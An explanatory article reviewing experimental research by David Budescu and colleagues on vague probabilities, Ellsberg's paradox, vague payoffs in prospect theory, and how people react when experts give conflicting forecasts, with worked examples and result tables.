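# David Budescu's research on vague probabilities, conflicting experts and decisions

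## What is a vague probability, and do people avoid it?

Many of the probabilities people act on are ranges. A surgeon may put the risk of a complication at 5% to 15%, and a forecaster may put the chance of a drought between 30% and 70%. Decision researchers call such a probability vague, or imprecise, and since the 1960s they have asked whether people avoid it. David Budescu, a psychologist at the University of Illinois and later at Fordham University, has run experiments with Karen Kramer, Kristine Kuhn and others to test when people avoid vague probabilities, when they seek them out, and how they react when experts contradict each other.

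### Ellsberg's two urns

Under *subjective expected utility*, the standard theory of rational choice, a person acts as if they hold one exact probability for each event and picks the option with the highest average utility. The person may not be able to state these probabilities, but an observer can work them out from the bets the person accepts. Budescu's research starts from a 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, in which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices between bets from which nobody can work out such probabilities.

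Two urns hold 100 balls each, all of them red or black. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix, anything from no red balls to 100. You choose an urn, draw one ball and win $100 if it has the winning colour. Which urn would you choose if red wins, and which if black wins? Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose the known urn both times, while a small minority chose the unknown urn both times.

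Let *p* be the probability that a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Black from that urn then has probability 1 − *p*. The prize is the same everywhere, so a person who follows the theory simply takes the urn with the better chance:

- Taking the known urn when red wins means that 0.5 > *p*.
- Taking the known urn when black wins means that 0.5 > 1 − *p*, and therefore *p* > 0.5.

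No number is both below and above one half. The size of the prize and the person's taste for risk make no difference, because both urns offer the same two outcomes. The minority contradict themselves in the same way, with the inequalities reversed. Someone who is indifferent both times is consistent, with *p* = 0.5, and so is someone who chooses the known urn for red and the unknown urn for black. The contradiction appears only when both answers are compared, so an experiment that asks about only one colour cannot detect it.

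Ellsberg reported that many people still took the known urn when it held only 49 balls of the winning colour, so the preference is not just a way of breaking a tie. He gathered these answers informally, but some came from people who knew the theory very well. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the theory's best-known foundation, was among those who wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over, even though those choices violated the axioms.

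A defender of the axioms can object that people are wrong to prefer the known urn, because the bad possibilities already count in their best estimate and giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg answered that a person who distrusts the estimate may sensibly want protection in case it is badly off, and that he saw no obvious reason why such a person would do worse in the long run. He proposed a rule to describe this behaviour. It scores each option as ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected payoff that seems reasonable), where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. With ρ = 0.75, the unknown urn counts as if it held 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 0 = 37.5 winning balls, whichever colour wins. The known urn counts as 50, so the person prefers it in both bets.

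### Why "vagueness"

Economists usually call the preference for the known urn "ambiguity aversion". Kramer and Budescu (1999), in *Modeling Ellsberg's Paradox in Vague-Vague Cases*, prefer "vagueness" or "imprecision" because they think these words describe the situation more accurately. For Ellsberg, ambiguity depended on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information, so the term covered both thin evidence and disagreement among experts.

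Budescu distinguishes vagueness from conflict. A probability is *vague* when people know only a range for it, such as 30% to 70%. The *midpoint* of that range is 50% and its *width* is 40 percentage points. Two forecasters who both say "30% to 70%" agree on a vague probability. If one says 30% and the other says 70%, they are in *conflict*, since they cannot both be right. Only an experiment can show whether people treat the two situations alike. *Vagueness avoidance* means choosing the more precise of two otherwise comparable options, or valuing it more highly, and *vagueness seeking* means the opposite. Researchers measure how much a person values a gamble by asking for a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount of money that the person values as much as the gamble.

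### When both urns are vague

Most experiments after Ellsberg used *precise-vague pairs*, in which one option has an exact probability. Kramer and Budescu were more interested in *vague-vague pairs*, in which both options have probability ranges and one range is wider. In many real decisions, no exact probability is available.

Earlier evidence on such pairs was limited and a little odd. Curley and Yates (1985), in *The center and range of the probability interval as factors affecting ambiguity*, had people choose between lotteries with the same midpoint and different widths. Avoidance of vagueness rose with the midpoint, and people were indifferent at midpoints of 40% or less. Width alone had no significant effect, which is surprising because it is the most obvious difference between two such lotteries. Kramer and Budescu summarise work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who used tasks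 such as pricing insurance and warranties and found that people sought vagueness when the probability of a gain was low.

For their own experiment, Kramer and Budescu recruited 107 undergraduates from an introductory psychology class at the University of Illinois. Each student saw 63 pairs of urns on a computer. Every urn held 100 red and blue marbles, and the two urns in a pair had the same midpoint, which was 20 red marbles in 15 pairs, 50 in 33 pairs and 80 in 15 pairs. Every pair appeared twice, once with red as the winning colour and once with blue, so each student made 126 choices, in random order. Students could answer "either urn", though the experimenters discouraged it. At the end, the computer picked one pair, and the student played both bets on that pair for $3 each. Twenty-one students won nothing, 59 won $3 and 27 won $6. The stakes were small but gave students some reason to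 answer honestly.

The main tallies cover 9,630 choices from the 45 pairs whose widths appeared at all three midpoints. Students chose the more precise urn in 51.4% of them and the vaguer urn in 27.0%, and were indifferent in 21.7%. Of the students, 79% avoided vagueness much more often than they sought it in precise-vague pairs, and 78% did so in vague-vague pairs.

The Ellsberg pattern, in which students chose the more precise urn for both colours, was the most common, appearing in 35.0% of precise-vague cases and 30.8% of vague-vague cases. Students chose the vaguer urn both times in 9.3% and 11.7% of cases, respectively. These two patterns contradict subjective expected utility, and together they made up about 44% and 43% of the paired answers. Another 38% and 39% fit the theory, because the student either switched urns with the colour or was indifferent both times. In the rest, the student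 was indifferent only once, which is not clear evidence for or against the theory. Removing the exact probability hardly weakened the paradox, but a large minority of answers did not show it.

Kramer and Budescu found that width did affect how often the Ellsberg pattern appeared. In precise-vague pairs, its frequency was 27% when the vague urn had a width of only 2 marbles and about 40% for widths of 30 to 40. In vague-vague pairs with midpoints of 20 and 80, it rose somewhat unevenly from 17% when the widths differed by 2 marbles to 38% when they differed by 38. This result goes against Curley and Yates's finding and rests on many more vague-vague pairs than they used.

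The Ellsberg pattern occurred about 6 percentage points more often than it would if the choices for red and for blue were independent. Kramer and Budescu conclude that the particular urns in a pair must partly determine the pattern, in addition to a constant preference for precision. This inference is shakier, because the same surplus would appear if some students disliked vagueness more than others did. Those who disliked it most would repeatedly choose the precise urn for both colours.

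### The chance of winning pulls in opposite directions

The midpoint had a more surprising effect. When blue wins, an urn with a midpoint of 20 red marbles has a midpoint of 80 winning ones, so the table averages the two rounds. Each cell shows the share of choices for the more precise urn, then the share for the vaguer urn.

| Winning marbles at the midpoint | Precise-vague pairs | Vague-vague pairs |
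|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% / 34% | 55% / 28% |
| 50 | 52% / 21% | 47% / 22% |
| 80 | 64% / 20% | 48% / 34% |

When one of the two urns was exact, students avoided vagueness more as their chances improved, but when both were vague, they avoided it most when their chances were poor. Even at low probabilities, the exact urn led the vague one by 47% to 34%, so the 1999 abstract overstates the first trend when it says that students preferred the vaguer urn. The abstract of the published chapter, *Exploring Ellsberg's Paradox in Vague-Vague Cases* (Kramer and Budescu, 2005), more carefully states that avoidance increased with the midpoint in one kind of pair and decreased in the other. Einhorn and Hogarth found vagueness seeking at low odds of a gain, but here those odds only weakened students' avoidance of vagueness when one urn was exact.

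One of Kramer and Budescu's two explanations is that people value security. Few people will give up an urn with exactly 80 winning marbles for a chance at a slightly better one. An urn with exactly 20 offers little worth protecting, so the upper end of the vague urn's range looks more tempting. When both urns are vague, neither is a safe option, so people compare the lowest number of winning marbles each could hold. The urn with the narrower range always guarantees more, which matters a great deal when the guarantee is close to zero and less when both urns guarantee plenty of winning marbles.

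The other explanation, which applies to vague-vague pairs, is that people guess the colors of the unknown marbles from the known ones. Suppose two urns of 100 marbles each have a midpoint of 70 red. The vaguer one has 50 marbles known to be red, 10 known to be blue and 40 unknown. Someone who assumes that the unknown marbles follow the same 5-to-1 ratio will expect about 83 red. The more precise urn has 60 known red, 20 known blue and 20 unknown, so the same reasoning gives 75 red. The vaguer urn therefore looks better if red wins, but the more precise urn looks better if blue wins, because it has 25 expected blue marbles against about 17. Avoidance of vagueness should then be weaker at high midpoints and stronger at low ones, as it was.

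The guessing explanation makes a definite prediction, but it cannot account for all the results. If the same vaguer urn is paired with an exact urn holding 70 red marbles, a person who guesses by ratio should again expect 83 red marbles in the vaguer urn and choose it. Students did the reverse in precise-vague pairs, favoring the exact urn most when the odds were good. For the explanation to hold, they would have to guess by ratio only when both urns are vague. The security explanation covers both kinds of pair, but only if the same motive grows with the midpoint in one kind and shrinks in the other. The experiment could not separate the two explanations.

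### Weighing the two ends of a range

To put a size on the avoidance, Kramer and Budescu assumed that people boil each range down to a single number by weighing its two ends:

*v* = *w* × lower end + (1 − *w*) × upper end

If urn 1 is the more precise urn, the log-odds of choosing it then equal *v*₁ − *v*₂. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of precise choices to vague choices, leaving out indifferent answers. If *w* is above 0.5, the lower end counts for more and people avoid vagueness. If *w* is exactly 0.5, only the midpoint counts. Ellsberg's rule has the same form, with *w* = 1 − ρ/2, when the best estimate is the midpoint.

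The fitted weights for the different midpoints and kinds of pair ran from 0.510 to 0.537. Kramer and Budescu were "surprised and somewhat disappointed", because weights so near the neutral value did not seem to match the obvious avoidance in the choices. They wondered whether the form of the model, the design or the fitting procedure had caused the mismatch.

Working an example through removes most of the puzzle. Their paper introduces three urns with a midpoint of 50 winning marbles: A holds 45 to 55, B holds 30 to 70 and C holds 15 to 85. The calculation that follows is not in the paper, but it needs only these urns and the weight of 0.517 that Kramer and Budescu estimated for vague-vague pairs at this midpoint:

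- A: 0.517 × 45 + 0.483 × 55 = 49.83
- B: 0.517 × 30 + 0.483 × 70 = 49.32
- C: 0.517 × 15 + 0.483 × 85 = 48.81

People prefer A to B by log-odds of 0.51, and B to C by the same amount, so about 62% of those who express a preference take the more precise urn in each pair. This is marked avoidance of vagueness, even though the weight that produces it looks almost neutral.

The reason is that widths are measured in marbles, so a small departure from 0.5 is multiplied by a large number. The midpoint is the same for both urns and cancels out, which leaves log-odds of (*w* − 0.5) × the difference in width, here 0.017 × 30. The model also assumes that one marble's worth of *v* shifts the log-odds by exactly one unit. If it assumed a tenth of a unit, the same choices would give a weight of 0.67. Both versions fit pairs with a common midpoint equally well, so the predicted share of choices, not the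 closeness of *w* to 0.5, shows how weak the avoidance is.

The two neighbouring pairs came out equal, although Kramer and Budescu had expected people to avoid vagueness more between A and B, because A comes close to certainty. Between B and C, they thought, people might decide that vagueness was unavoidable and be drawn to C's upper end of 85. The single-weight model cannot represent this difference, so they also fitted a version with separate weights for the two urns. At a midpoint of 50, the estimates were 0.507 for the narrower urn and 0.515 for the wider one.

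With those weights, the same example gives log-odds of 0.53 for A against B and 0.77 for B against C, or shares of 63% and 68% for the more precise urn. The paper does not make this calculation either. Avoidance is stronger in the vaguer pair, the opposite of what Kramer and Budescu expected.

They nonetheless report that the data confirmed their prediction at middle and high midpoints. They are right in the sense that the model predicts less avoidance when the narrower urn becomes vaguer and the wider one stays the same. But that change also makes the two urns more alike, which would reduce avoidance anyway. When the difference in width is held fixed, as in the A, B and C example, the fitted weights support the prediction only at a midpoint of 80, where they are 0.536 for the narrower urn and 0.525 for the wider one. The gaps between these weights are small, and the estimates pool many choices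 by the same 107 students, so even the direction of the effect is less certain than the standard errors of 0.001 to 0.004 suggest.

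## How do people value gambles when the odds or the payoffs are ranges?

In Kramer and Budescu's urns, only the chance of winning was vague, and the prize was a fixed $3. Payoffs are often vague too. A town may not know how likely a flood is, and may expect one to cost between $2 million and $10 million. When payoffs can be ranges, the preference for precision is much harder to find, and in some experiments people prefer vagueness.

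Kuhn and Budescu (1996), in *The Relative Importance of Probabilities, Outcomes, and Vagueness in Hazard Risk-Decisions*, asked 72 people to choose between two health or environmental hazards at a time and to rate how risky the hazards were. The hazards differed in the probability of a loss, the size of the loss, and how precisely each of these was stated.

Almost as many people sought vagueness as avoided it. Each person was fairly consistent, so someone who disliked a vague probability tended to dislike a vague loss too. The average for such a group could be close to neutral even if no individual was.

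These attitudes to vagueness had a limited influence on what people chose. Most choices fitted a simpler rule, in which a person cares mainly about either the probability or the size of the loss and takes the hazard that looks better on that feature. Attitude to vagueness helped to predict the choices this rule could not settle. Many participants also chose the hazard they had rated as riskier, so a single task is a poor guide to how a person feels about vagueness in general.

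### Which number comes first

The wording of a probability also matters. Kuhn (1997), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, gave people scenarios about consumer purchases, marketing decisions and medical treatments, and asked whether they preferred an option with a precise or a vague probability. Some scenarios were framed positively and others negatively. For example, a treatment that succeeds in 60% to 80% of cases can also be described as failing in 20% to 40%. People liked the vague option more when the framing was negative.

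The negative frame had this effect except when the scenario gave a numerical range with the higher value first, as in "40% to 20%". In a statement about failure, the higher number is worse, so these readers saw the worse figure first. Kuhn attributes the difference to a primacy effect, in which the number people read first has more influence.

Kuhn's second experiment suggests that framing works by changing people's guesses about the likelihood behind a vague description. The guesses were more favourable under negative framing. Someone who reads "20% to 40%" and concludes that the true risk of failure is probably near 20% has a good reason to take the vague option, whether or not they like vagueness. Choices alone cannot show whether people like vagueness or are guessing optimistically. A preference based on an optimistic guess might disappear if a trusted source said that 30% was the best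 estimate.

### Naming a price for a vague gamble

Comparing vague probabilities with vague payoffs requires a way to make them equally vague. Budescu, Kuhn and Kramer (2001), in *Beyond Ellsberg's paradox*, used expected value, which is the probability of a payoff multiplied by its size. They call two gambles equally vague if their possible expected values cover the same range. Take these two invented gambles:

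- a 50% chance of winning between $20 and $60, with an expected value between $10 and $30
- a 25% to 75% chance of winning exactly $40, also with an expected value between $10 and $30

Both gambles have an average expected value of $20. If people consistently prefer one, the reason could be whether the odds or the payoff is vague, but it cannot be the amount of vagueness.

*Modeling certainty equivalents for imprecise gambles* (Budescu, Kuhn and colleagues, 2002) provides the fullest test of this idea. It reports two experiments in which participants gave certainty equivalents for precise and vague gambles. The first used only gains, and the second used both gains and losses.

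Participants in these experiments cared more about how precise the payoffs were than how precise the probabilities were. They clearly preferred vague gains to precise ones, but avoided vagueness in losses. They shared no strong attitude to vague probabilities, so the classic dislike of unknown odds was weak or absent.

Budescu and his co-authors attribute the greater influence of payoffs to people having to name a sum of money, which directs their attention to the amounts in the gamble. If this is right, payoffs should outweigh odds by less when people choose between gambles instead of pricing them.

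They explain the difference between gains and losses by people's goals. Someone who hopes to win focuses on the most they could win, and someone who fears a loss focuses on the most they could lose. Focusing on the largest amount in the range therefore makes vagueness attractive for gains and unattractive for losses.

### Adding ranges to prospect theory

Budescu and colleagues turned this account into an extension of *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles with exact probabilities and payoffs. In that theory, people first go through an editing phase, where they simplify the options and sort outcomes into gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as their present wealth. Then, in the evaluation phase, they multiply the subjective value of each outcome by a weight that depends on its probability.

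Subjective value does not grow in proportion to money. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. Losses also hurt more than equal gains please. When people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, they tend to give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones.

The extension adds an operation called "vagueness resolution" to the editing phase. As in Kramer and Budescu's model of urn choices, people replace each range with a weighted average of its two ends. They then evaluate the gamble as if it had been precise from the start. For a gamble with only one possible gain or loss, the calculation is:

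value of the gamble = π(*p*\*) × *v*(*x*\*)

Here *p*\* is the single number that replaces the probability range, and *x*\* replaces the payoff range. The function π turns a probability into a decision weight, and *v* turns money into subjective value. The weights on the two ends of a range reflect how much each end stands out.

Suppose a payoff lies between $20 and $60, and a person puts a weight of 0.6 on the end that stands out more, which is $60 in both of these cases:

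- As a gain, the range counts as 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $20 = $44.
- As a loss, it counts as 0.6 × (−$60) + 0.4 × (−$20) = −$44.

The midpoint is $40. This person would rather have a chance at the vague gain than the same chance at exactly $40, and would rather risk losing exactly $40 than risk the vague loss. The shapes of π and *v* do not affect this ranking, as long as the two gambles have the same probability and more money is always better.

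Prospect theory needs some such addition because without it the theory would tend to predict that people avoid vague gains and seek vague losses, the opposite of what participants in the 2002 experiments did. Suppose a person treats "$20 to $60" as a coin toss between the two ends, and the subjective value of a gain is the square root of the amount. The average of the two square roots is about 6.11, the subjective value of roughly $37, so the vague gain would be worth less than $40. With the mirror-image curve for losses, the vague loss would feel like losing about $37, which is better than losing $40.

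The estimated weights agreed with the pattern in people's valuations, but this is weak evidence for the model because the weights came from those same valuations. A weight above one half on the better end of a range is just another way of describing vagueness seeking. Predicting how people value a new kind of gamble would be a stronger test of the model.

### Gambles that can win or lose

Budescu and Templin (2008), in *Valuation of Vague Prospects with Mixed Outcomes*, tested the model on gambles that could end in a gain or a loss. Forty people directly named certainty equivalents for gambles with vague payoffs, and also made series of pairwise comparisons from which the experimenters inferred the equivalents.

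One mixed gamble might be a coin toss that wins $20 to $60 or loses exactly $40, and another a toss that wins exactly $40 or loses $20 to $60. Both ranges have a midpoint of $40. With the earlier weight of 0.6, the first toss counts as a gain of $44 against a loss of $40, and the second as a gain of $40 against a loss of $44. The model therefore implies that people should overvalue the first toss and undervalue the second, relative to a toss that wins or loses exactly $40.

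They did, and participants also sought vagueness in pure gains and avoided it in pure losses, as in 2002. But the weights changed in mixed gambles, where people's attitudes to vague gains and vague losses were slightly weaker and closer to each other than in gambles with only gains or only losses. The model correctly predicted the direction of these attitudes, but exact valuations of mixed gambles would require estimating its weights again.

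Vagueness had a stronger effect on gains than on losses. This is compatible with loss aversion in an extension of prospect theory, because the endpoint weights determine what amount a range counts as, while loss aversion describes how bad losing that amount feels. For example, a person could give a weight of 0.6 to the top of a range of gains and only 0.55 to the worst end of a range of losses. A range of $20 to $60 would then count as a gain of $44 or a loss of $42, and the loss could still hurt more than the gain pleased.

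A larger experiment by another team also found that people liked vague gains. In *An experiment on outcome uncertainty*, Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) had 279 students in Alicante value 50 lotteries with prizes between €0 and €15. One group knew all the prizes. A second group did not know the two middle prizes but knew that they were drawn at random from the whole-euro amounts from €1 to €14, all equally likely. A third group knew only that the two prizes were different whole numbers in that range.

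Average certainty equivalents rose as information fell, from 43.4% of the top prize (about €6.50) to 47.2% (about €7.10) and then 50.9% (about €7.60). The difference between the second and third groups is more telling. Neither group knew the middle prizes, and the third was more optimistic even though the only difference was that it hadn't been told how the experimenters had drawn them.

Albarrán and colleagues also asked whether people settle on one number for an unknown payoff before they evaluate a lottery, much as vagueness resolution requires, or evaluate every possible payoff and average the results, as standard theory recommends. They report that about 60% of choices fit the standard procedure and 40% fit the single-number one. But the 95% confidence interval for the standard share runs from below zero to above one, so the data are compatible with nearly everyone using the standard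 procedure or nearly everyone using the other. The order of steps in Budescu's model remains a plausible assumption with little direct evidence.

### The same people, opposite attitudes

Du and Budescu (2005), in *The Effects of Imprecise Probabilities and Outcomes in Evaluating Investment Options*, put the same people through every condition. This ruled out different participants as an explanation for differences in the results, which comparisons between experiments might not. The investments had vague probabilities, vague payoffs or both, and involved gains or losses. Participants sometimes priced them and sometimes chose between them.

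Participants' attitudes to vagueness reversed between vague probabilities and vague payoffs, between gains and losses, and between pricing and choice. Du and Budescu conclude that attitudes to vagueness predict investors' behavior only to a limited extent. Economists sometimes explain odd prices in financial markets by assuming that investors dislike vagueness. This experiment does not rule out such explanations, but economists who offer them have to specify what is vague and whether investors see themselves as winning or losing.

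Studies of vague probabilities alone also suggest that people don't always avoid them. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), a working paper based on more than 500 participants, found the usual avoidance for moderately likely gains, but not as a general rule for losses or unlikely gains. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes research in which investors often avoided vague odds for likely gains and sought them for unlikely gains and for losses. If attitudes reverse like this, an experiment that mixes these cases may well find no common attitude, as the 2002 experiments did.

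People tend to avoid vague odds for likely gains and accept or seek them for losses. The pattern nearly reverses when people price gambles with vague payoffs, where they seek vagueness in gains and avoid it in losses. One exception is that Budescu, Broomell and colleagues found, in *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses*, that people would pay a high premium for a safe action when the probability of a loss was vague.

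### Why investors might want precision after all

The results in Du and Budescu's *The value of being precise* (2021) fit this picture least well. The paper reports three experiments on investment decisions. In the first two, participants preferred precise information and disliked extreme vagueness. They saw vague investments as riskier and put less money into them. In the second, they also preferred vague payoffs to vague probabilities. In the third, people gave more precise estimates for familiar investments, and familiarity affected estimates of payoffs more than estimates of probabilities.

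The 2002 findings for gains are compatible with the preference for vague payoffs over vague probabilities, but not with the general preference for precision. If people look mainly at the best possible gain, a range of returns should attract investors, yet these participants invested less when returns were given as a range.

One likely reason is the difference between pricing a gamble and deciding how much to invest. Besides the 2002 experiments, Albarrán and colleagues list several others in which people sought vagueness in payoffs, and most of these asked for prices. They count Kuhn and Budescu's hazard experiment, which used ratings and choices, as a case of aversion, although people who sought vagueness and people who avoided it were almost equally common. The 2005 reversal between pricing and choice is better evidence that the task matters, because the same people did both tasks.

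Another factor is whether a precise alternative is available. A person who prices a vague gamble may have nothing precise to compare it with, while an investor can usually put the money elsewhere. Albarrán and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Kfir Eliaz and Pietro Ortoleva in which people avoided uncertainty mainly when one option was free of it. Only 11% of participants chose the more uncertain option when just the probabilities were unknown. When the prize was unknown too, and every option involved some uncertainty, more than half of those who had picked the sure option switched to the more uncertain one.

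The width of the range may also matter. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts* (2011), Du, Budescu and colleagues found in three experiments that investors liked slightly imprecise earnings forecasts best, and that the appeal faded as the range widened. They argue that investors first ask whether a single figure or a range suits the subject, and then look for the narrowest range that seems reasonable. An exact forecast of next year's earnings can look falsely confident, while a very wide one isn't much use. This would explain the dislike of extreme vagueness in 2021, but not the preference for precise figures over modest ranges. It also applies only when the range is somebody's forecast, because the range in a laboratory gamble is set by the rules and its width doesn't show how much anyone knows.

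Finally, investors may not see a positive return as a gain. In *Effects of Outcome and Probabilistic Ambiguity on Managerial Choices*, Ho, Keller and Keltyka (2002) gave 79 MBA students single-figure benchmarks. When a payoff was vague in a problem framed as a decision under certainty, most students avoided vagueness in gains and sought it in losses, the reverse of Budescu's pattern. They often described the vague option as risky even though it was presented as certain. A benchmark may have this effect because it works as a target. If an exact option meets the target, choosing a range adds the danger of falling short, but if the exact option misses it, a range offers some hope of reaching it.

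Suppose an investor puts in $40 and will get back between $20 and $60. If she thinks only of the money coming back, she sees a vague gain. With a weight of 0.6 on the top of the range, it counts as 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $20 = $44, so investing looks better than keeping the $40. If she instead compares the return with her original $40, she sees anything from a loss of $20 to a profit of $20. If the possible loss gets the weight of 0.6, the range counts as 0.6 × (−$20) + 0.4 × $20 = −$4, and keeping the money looks better. The model allows both answers because it does not specify which reference point an investor will use, or which end of a range will stand out when one end is a loss and the other a gain.

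## Do people react differently when experts disagree?

Suppose two scientists forecast how far the sea will rise at a port over the next 50 years. They might agree on a range of 10 to 40 inches, or they might conflict, with one saying 10 inches and the other 40. The midpoint and width of the range are the same in both cases.

But the scientists have told the port different things in the two cases. When both give the range, they both accept that the sea could rise by 25 inches, but when one says 10 and the other says 40, neither has predicted 25. It may still be the best guess if each scientist could easily be wrong, because averaging forecasts cancels some of their errors. But if one of them is exactly right, 25 is wrong. The port also has to ask why they disagree and whom to believe.

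### Conflict aversion

Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) compared how people react when two equally believable sources disagree and when two sources agree on a vague but equally informative message. Across three studies, people generally preferred the vague agreement, which Smithson called *conflict aversion*, and found the conflicting sources less credible.

The preference was clear when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. They even preferred conflict between experts when a bad outcome was very likely or a good one was unlikely.

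Smithson offers two explanations. One is that disagreement makes people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. The other is that people who hear conflicting sources have to disagree with at least one of them, while those who hear a shared range can agree with both sources and only have to accept the uncertainty. Distrust can't fully explain people's preferences, because those changed depending on whether the outcome was good or bad, while people found conflicting sources less credible in both cases.

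People's reactions also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025) had people choose between a small sure amount and a larger uncertain one. Choices did not detectably differ between uncertainty that came from a range and uncertainty that came from a conflict. But when people chose directly between a vague lottery and an otherwise identical conflicting one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. Dan and colleagues suggest that people who see a conflict by itself turn it into a range, so that "25%" and "75%" become "25% to 75%", and that conflict bothers them once they can compare it with a range.

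Conflict aversion also seems to be a separate trait from the vagueness avoidance that people show when choosing between Ellsberg's urns. In a brain-imaging experiment, Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (*Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, 2015) found that participants disliked conflict more than vagueness, and that the two attitudes did not correlate. A person's choice between urns may therefore be a poor predictor of how that person will react when experts disagree.

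### Insurers and other people facing losses

Insurers regularly use expert advice to price risks. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked 80 US insurers to imagine covering 1,000 homes, with claims of $100,000 for each damaged home. Two modelling firms estimated the yearly probability of damage. Either both said 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other 2%. The table shows the average premium (a geometric mean) for one year of cover.

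| Hazard | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |

When experts disagreed, insurers charged more for floods and hurricanes, which can be catastrophic for an insurer, and less for ordinary house fires than when experts agreed on a range. Only the fire difference was statistically significant, and only barely for these one-year premiums (p = 0.049). Across all three hazards, premiums were 4.5% higher when experts disagreed, which could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that insurers dislike disagreement about catastrophes.

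Premiums were clearly higher under both kinds of uncertainty than for an exact 1% probability, but averaging could account for much of the difference. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who simply averages the two figures would charge a quarter more. This does not affect the comparison between range and conflict, because both use the same two figures.

The fire results are also evidence against the idea that people avoid conflict because they distrust the experts. All 26 insurers who saw the firms agree on 1% for fire considered them competent, but only 15 of the 25 who saw them disagree did. If doubts about the experts raised premiums, insurers should have charged more when the firms disagreed than when both firms gave the same range, but they charged less.

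Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found even clearer evidence that people mind conflict less than shared imprecision. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, they asked 61 engineering students in Paris to value gambles with an imaginary loss of €1,000. When both experts put the risk at 10%, students considered the gamble as bad as a sure loss of €146 on average. The figure was €221 when both experts gave a range of 0% to 20%, and €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%.

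Baillon and colleagues think that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain. An expert who says 0% has ruled the loss out, while neither expert does so when both say "0% to 20%". If so, people should also treat a loss as more likely when one expert says 80% and the other 100% than when both say "80% to 100%", and they did. At probabilities in between, where neither expert claimed certainty, conflict and vagueness had similar effects.

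In a second experiment, they asked students in Rotterdam for their best estimate of the probability. When the experts said 80% and 100%, the average answer was 91%, a reliable but tiny shift from the midpoint of 90%. When the experts said 0% and 20%, there was no reliable shift. The students' stated beliefs support the explanation only weakly. All the losses were hypothetical.

### Three forecasts of the same sea

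Budescu and Daniel Benjamin compared vagueness, conflict and a mixture of the two in experiments published in 2018. In Study 1, 130 students in New York read about ports in Southern California that needed protection from rising seas. Each student saw three pairs of expert forecasts of sea-level rise, in random order. Each pair spanned 10 to 40 inches over 50 years. For each pair, students gave a best guess and a range of likely values, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

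| The two forecasts, in inches | Mean best guess | Mean width of estimated range | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 and 10–40 | 25.9 | 23.3 | 4.28 |
| 10 and 40 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 3.78 |
| 10–25 and 25–40 | 25.2 | 20.1 | 3.98 |

The best guesses did not differ significantly. Students were most confident when the experts gave the same range and least confident when the experts gave conflicting point estimates. The students always made the range narrower than the 30 inches the experts had covered, and they narrowed it most when the experts gave adjoining ranges.

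Benjamin and Budescu conclude that vagueness and conflict add up when people make estimates, but that people compromise between the two when they rate their confidence. The narrow estimates have a simpler possible explanation, which is that the number 25 appears twice in the adjoining ranges. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, measures vagueness by the variance within each expert's figures and conflict by the variance between the experts' averages. Applying his formulas to these forecasts gives:

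- shared range: 225 for vagueness + 0 for conflict = 225
- conflicting points: 0 + 225 = 225
- adjoining ranges: 56.25 + 56.25 = 112.5

The numbers in the adjoining forecasts are only half as dispersed, so a student who reacts to the numbers on the screen would give a narrower range. Benjamin and Budescu suggest that the endpoint shared by the two forecasts drew people's attention. But that is a poor reason to narrow the range, because someone who trusts both experts equally, and considers every value within each expert's range equally likely, ends up with the same even spread from 10 to 40 as when both experts give that whole range.

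Students also bet $10 on each best guess and could bid for insurance against losing the bet. Under the shared range, 12% refused insurance outright and 5% bid enough to guarantee it, compared with 6% and 9% under conflict. The difference was significant but came from a small minority, as 87% of students followed the same strategy throughout.

At the end, students saw all three pairs together and rated them on eight qualities, such as credibility and completeness. They rated the shared range best and the conflicting points worst on seven of the eight. Their ratings for precision did not differ, even though "10" and "40" are exact figures. Students may have been judging how precise the two experts' answers were when taken together.

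Benjamin and Budescu also varied whether the forecasts came from one climate model or two, and from one set of starting conditions or two. These are different reasons experts might disagree, since two runs of one model can differ because of their starting conditions, while two models may differ in how they represent the climate. These differences had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured.

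### Overlap and asymmetry

Study 2 was larger, with 937 valid respondents, most of them from a national online panel. Each saw the shared range, the conflicting points and one of 30 mixed sets, in which the two experts gave different ranges. All the sets again ran from 10 to 40 inches.

The mixed sets varied in *overlap*, which can take four forms. These examples are invented, but they fit the definitions:

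- intersecting: 10–30 and 20–40
- nested: 10–40 and 20–30
- adjoining: 10–25 and 25–40
- separate: 10–20 and 30–40

People's ratings of the forecasts depended on whether the experts' ranges overlapped. They rated intersecting and nested ranges much like the shared range. They rated separate ranges much like conflicting points, and did the same with adjoining ranges, even though these touch at one value.

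The sets also varied in *asymmetry*, which affected people's estimates. For example, the pairs 10–15 with 15–40 and 10–35 with 35–40 both run from 10 to 40 inches, but the average of the two midpoints is 20 inches in the first pair and 30 in the second. People's best guesses were about 1.3 to 1.4 inches below this average when it lay towards the low end or in the middle of the range, but 4.8 inches below it when it lay towards the high end.

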